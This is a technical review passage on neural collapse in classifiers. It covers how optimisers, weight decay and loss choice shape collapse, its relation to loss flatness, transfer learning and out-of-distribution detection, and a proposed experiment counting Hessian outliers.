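*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* trained 3,888 networks, one for each combination of two small convolutional architectures (ResNet9 and VGG9), three datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), six optimisers, and 108 settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The analysis covers only the networks that reached 99 per cent training accuracy, about 2,500 in total.

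The six optimisers form three pairs, and in each pair one optimiser uses coupled weight decay and the other uses decoupled weight decay. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and Signum keeps only the sign of each averaged gradient entry. The table gives the final measurements for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST in one standard set-up. Lower values mean that the network is closer to collapse, and an NC3 value of about 1.41 means that the classifier weights are unrelated to the class means.

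| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | Decoupled | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

The study explains the difference by following the sum of the C classifier vectors. The centred class means add up to zero, so under NC3 the sum of the classifier vectors must also be zero relative to their size. Under SGD, the cross-entropy gradient never changes this sum, because each example's errors p − y add up to zero across the classes, so only weight decay can shrink it.

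With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.005, the sum halves about every 13,900 steps, or 30 epochs of FashionMNIST in batches of 128. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this to three epochs if the decay is coupled, because momentum then accumulates the decay along with the gradient. Momentum does not speed up decoupled decay. This probably explains why SGDW trailed SGD in the table, and why SGDW's best run, which had a higher learning rate, matched SGD.

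Optimisers that use only the signs of the gradient entries can prevent NC3, even if the features already form a simplex ETF. With ten classes, the gradient in each feature coordinate then has one negative entry and nine positive ones. These entries sum to zero, but their signs sum to 8, so every step pushes the sum of the classifier vectors away from zero. With decoupled decay of strength λ, each coordinate of that sum settles at a size of 8/λ, and the cosine between the classifier matrix and the matrix of class means is 0.6.

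This failure comes from an extra part of W, not from the features. That part is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect how the classifier ranks the classes. AdamW can also prevent the full four-part pattern while still producing nearly collapsed features, which are what matter for the claim about dimension. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3 value, NC1 was 0.01 and NC2 was 0.14, as low as in the best run of any other optimiser in the comparison, but NC3 was still 0.49.

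The researchers also split a fixed total weight decay between the coupled and decoupled forms when training ResNet9 on MNIST. Moving more of it to the coupled form steadily improved NC2 and NC3 but left validation accuracy almost unchanged. They measured features, classifier weights and accuracy, but not curvature or gradient direction.

### Depth, activation and the size of the features

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) studied how quickly networks collapse. Rupa trained fully connected networks and ResNet-20s with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then switched to the squared loss. A network counted as collapsed once its total within-class scatter fell below 1 per cent of the scatter between classes, or below 5 per cent if it could not reach 1 per cent.

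The choice of loss affected collapse. A five-layer network trained on MNIST with cross-entropy reached 99 per cent training accuracy within 20 epochs, but its scatter ratio never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs. Similar networks trained with the squared loss collapsed by about epoch 300.

Increasing weight decay sped up collapse only up to a point. Collapse occurred at epoch 380 with a weight decay of 0.00001 and at about epoch 290 with 0.00005 or 0.0001. At 0.0005 the ratio stalled near 0.03, which Rupa describes as preventing collapse. This description depends on the 1 per cent limit, since 0.03 is lower than any NC1 value in the optimiser table.

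Wider networks collapsed sooner, at epoch 257 with 1,024 units per layer and epoch 383 with 128. The evidence on depth is less clear. Rupa reports that networks with three layers collapsed fastest, but judged those with two and three layers by the 5 per cent limit and deeper ones by the 1 per cent limit. Under the 1 per cent limit, networks with five layers took 297 epochs and those with seven took 340. The activation function also made a difference, as networks with SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, levelled off near the 5 per cent limit and did not cleanly cross it.

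Rupa's main finding concerns the average length of the feature vectors at the moment of collapse, which was about 1.05 for the fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST that met the 1 per cent limit. It varied by only 6 per cent across runs with different depths and weight decays. For ResNet-20 on the same images, it was 5.87.

To test whether reaching this length triggers collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 just before the switch to the squared loss. This changed the average feature length from 16 to 5 or 49, but in every run the length returned to about 1.1 by the time the network collapsed. Neither change significantly shifted the time of collapse. Rupa concludes that the squared loss and weight decay drive both feature length and collapse, and that feature length does not cause collapse.

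The intervention changes the scale of the features but not their scatter relative to the distances between classes, so it does not test what collapse itself does. Rupa recorded the length of the gradient, but not its direction or the Hessian.

### Collapse and flatness under delayed generalisation

Networks sometimes fit their training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay called grokking. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used this delay to see which changes inside a network coincide with generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The features began to cluster by class while the network was still only memorising. Relative flatness, a measure of curvature, stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply only when accuracy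 on new examples began to rise.

Timing alone can't show which change matters, so the team also tried to prevent collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a term in the loss that rewards scatter within classes and penalises distance between class means. Clustering weakened throughout training, and the angles between class means moved far from those of a simplex ETF. Training and validation accuracy were the same as without the term.

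This is good evidence that a network can generalise without strong collapse, but the result holds only under narrow conditions. The penalty worked only at a strength of 0.001. Weaker penalties had almost no effect, and a penalty of 0.01 made training unstable. Validation accuracy was about 78 per cent. Adding data augmentation and adapting the network to small images raised accuracy to 94 per cent, but the penalty then no longer weakened the clustering. The runs also used no weight decay, so the unpenalised network may not have been strongly collapsed either.

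Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring curvature. Relative flatness combines the Hessian of the last layer with the size of its weights, and low values mean a flat loss. For cross-entropy, Han and colleagues computed it as

‖W‖² × average of (1 − Σ_c p_c²)‖h‖²

where p_c is the probability given to class c. This formula depends on the size of the weights, the size of the features and the network's confidence. It does not depend on whether the features of a class lie close together. Two networks with equal norms and equal confidence get the same value even if only one has collapsed, so it is not surprising that the penalty on clustering left flatness unchanged.

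The measure also cannot be used to count outliers, because it is based on the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.01 have the same trace.

Han and colleagues prove that collapse leads to flatness, but in their proof the flatness comes from growing weights. Suppose that ten centred class means have length one and form a simplex ETF, and that each classifier vector is s times its class mean. The upper bound on relative flatness is about 90 for s = 5 and 0.00009 for s = 20, although the features are identical. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the loss can stay sharp under perfect collapse.

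The claim that flatness is necessary rests on an experiment with a second penalty, which rewards sharpness. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60 per cent with this penalty and recovered after the team removed it at epoch 200. But the penalty also rewards uncertain predictions, since 1 − Σ_c p_c² is largest when all classes are equally likely. The team fixed the feature length at one and capped ‖W‖ at 50, so for ten classes the formula cannot exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. The measured value just before removal was 2,210. The network was apparently close to maximum uncertainty, which could explain its poor accuracy without reference to curvature.

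### Transfer to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2022) that collapse could help a network learn new classes from a few examples. According to Han and colleagues, Galanti's team found that features cluster for unseen test images and even for classes absent from training, and credited collapse with improving transfer.

Tight clusters help because they make class means easy to estimate. Suppose two new classes have means one unit apart, and their features scatter by 0.1 in each of 100 directions. A single labelled example then typically lies one unit from its class mean, so it is a poor estimate of that mean. If the scatter is 0.01, the example typically lies only 0.1 from the mean, which is close enough to locate the class.

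Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about transfer in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained networks on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on eight other image datasets. Each network had an encoder followed by a two-layer projector. They kept the encoder from collapsing with a penalty that increased the distance from each feature vector to its nearest neighbour, and pushed the projector towards collapse by freezing its weights in the form of a simplex ETF.

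Transfer was measured by training a new classifier on the network's features for each dataset. In a VGG17 network, the NC1 ratio was 2.2 in the encoder and 0.39 in the projector. The new classifiers misclassified 42 per cent of images with the encoder's features and 66 per cent with the projector's. The encoder's features also gave lower error in ResNet-18 and a small image transformer.

The projector also comes later in the network than the encoder, and features near the output usually transfer worse, as in the tunnel experiments of Masarczyk and colleagues. Comparing the same layer in two networks is more informative. Replacing batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch raised NC1 from 1.4 to 2.2 and cut the transfer error from 52 to 42 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet-100 hardly changed. The new normalisation could still have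 helped transfer in some way other than by reducing collapse.

The two sides tested collapse under different conditions. Galanti, György and Hutter's argument requires the new classes to form tight, separate clusters, and it applies most strongly when labelled examples are scarce. Such clusters are plausible when the new classes resemble the old ones and differ from one another in similar ways. Harun and colleagues studied datasets such as flowers, birds and aircraft, where telling classes apart can depend on details that the original labels did not capture. Hui and colleagues studied the clearest case of this, in which the new classes were subdivisions of the old ones.

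Collapse within the training classes is also separate from clustering of the new classes. A network with both would transfer well, but a network could also collapse its training classes without clustering new ones. Harun and colleagues measured the effect of NC1 on ImageNet-100 images, so their result does not show that tight clusters of new classes are harmful.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Collapse has a clearer benefit when a network has to recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) measures the distance from an image's features to every class mean, adjusted for the scatter within classes. A familiar image usually lies close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances tend to vary more than those of an unfamiliar image. In a perfect simplex ETF, an image at one class mean is at distance zero from that mean and equally far from the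 rest, while an image at the centre is the same distance from all of them.

Kim and Yoon combined the variation in these distances with the distance to the nearest mean to get a score that outperformed the other methods they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They applied it to trained networks and did not alter collapse, so their results show that the geometry is useful for detection, but not what happens when the geometry changes.

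Harun and colleagues changed the degree of collapse. Their detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that a network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. In VGG17, this error was 88 per cent using the encoder and 65 per cent using the more collapsed projector. The table compares other projectors with their final design, which had an NC1 ratio of 0.393 and a detection error of 65.1 per cent.

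| Projector | NC1 | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights instead of frozen ones | 0.498 | 74.0 |
| No normalisation of feature length | 0.579 | 68.9 |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4 |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 69.7 |

The projectors in the first two rows were less collapsed than the final design and detected unfamiliar images less well, as Harun and colleagues predict. Those in the last two rows also detected them less well, even though they were more collapsed than the final design. In the image transformer, the full method improved detection even though NC1 was slightly higher than in an ordinary network. Stronger collapse may help detection, but these results show that other properties of the projector matter at least as much.

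These networks were also far from complete collapse. *Optimizer choice matters* objects that Harun and colleagues trained with AdamW and that NC3 values around 0.5 do not indicate true collapse. This objection applies more to the word "collapse" than to the comparison, which mainly uses NC1. But it means the results describe degrees of clustering, at ratios between about 0.3 and 6. Harun and colleagues report that their encoder penalty raised the rank of the features, but they did not report the Hessian or the direction of the gradient.

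### When stronger feature learning hurts

Training that greatly changes the features can make a classifier worse. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues showed this with a modified version of MNIST in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024). They encoded the correct digit in the first ten pixels of each training image, so a network could classify the image from either the code or the picture. In the test images, these pixels encoded a random digit, so only the picture was useful.

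A four-layer network trained in full learned to rely on the code and did poorly on the test images. The same network did better, and used the whole picture, when only its last layer was trained and the earlier ones kept their random starting values. The fully trained network needed only its ten leading feature directions to produce its outputs, while the other used many more. The tendency to keep only a few directions was harmful here because the easiest directions to learn were misleading.

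The result depends on a shortcut that works in training but fails in the test. Nam and colleagues found the opposite order on ordinary MNIST, where a convolutional network reached 99.1 per cent test accuracy when trained in full and 96.8 per cent when only the last layer was trained. Freezing the earlier layers also prevents all feature learning, not only collapse, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of collapse.

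Their other experiments support the same conclusion without the artificial code. They compared the features with the network's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the features vary only in the directions needed to produce the outputs, and equally in each. Neural collapse is one case that scores 0. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.031 with correct labels and 0.034 with fully shuffled ones, although test accuracy fell from 95.0 to 9.5 per cent.

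Increasing weight decay from zero to 0.001 lowered the score from 0.05 to 0.003 and raised test accuracy from 93.5 to 94.8 per cent. Stronger collapse can therefore accompany better accuracy, worse accuracy or no useful accuracy, depending on how the labels relate to the images. Nam and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the features, but not those of the loss Hessian.

### Counting outliers at equal loss

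One could test directly whether collapse causes the sharp directions by training two networks on the same images to the same training loss, keeping one of them from collapsing, and counting the Hessian outliers in both. The losses have to match because curvature under cross-entropy shrinks as a network becomes more confident, so a difference in loss would change the eigenvalues even if collapse had no effect.

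*Optimizer choice matters* describes two ResNet9 networks that would be a suitable starting point. They were trained with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise identical settings, and ended with almost exactly the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. Both Hessian spectra could be estimated with the Lanczos method, which Papyan used on much larger networks. The penalty of Han and colleagues might give a stronger contrast, provided the penalised network reached the same cross-entropy loss. The Hessians should then be computed from the cross-entropy loss without the penalty.

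The result would depend on which directions the remaining scatter lies in. If it is spread over many directions, it can be far larger in total than the scatter between classes and still leave ten outliers, as in softmax regression on ten noisy clusters.

Scatter along a single direction can add an outlier even when the features are much closer to collapse. Under the squared loss, the Hessian of the last layer has the same eigenvalues as the average of hhᵀ, each repeated once per class. If ten class means are perpendicular and have length one, the average has ten eigenvalues of 0.1. Adding scatter with a variance of 0.2 along one new direction gives the average an eleventh eigenvalue, larger than the other ten, even though this scatter is only 0.22 times the scatter between classes. A single NC1 value would therefore not predict the number of outliers, so the test should report the scatter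 in each direction.

If both networks had about C outliers, complete collapse would not be necessary for them. Their cause would still be unclear, because the number of outputs can also give a count near C. The linear layers that Garrod and Keating attached to a ResNet would allow a sharper comparison. In one such layer, complete collapse leaves 100 of a possible 640 Hessian eigenvalues nonzero, so preventing it at the same loss should make some of the other 540 nonzero.

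Comparing the same two networks could show whether collapse affects the gradient. Researchers would need to train both with the same level of noise and compute the gradient on the full training set, because Song and colleagues found that noise alone can move the gradient into or out of the top subspace.
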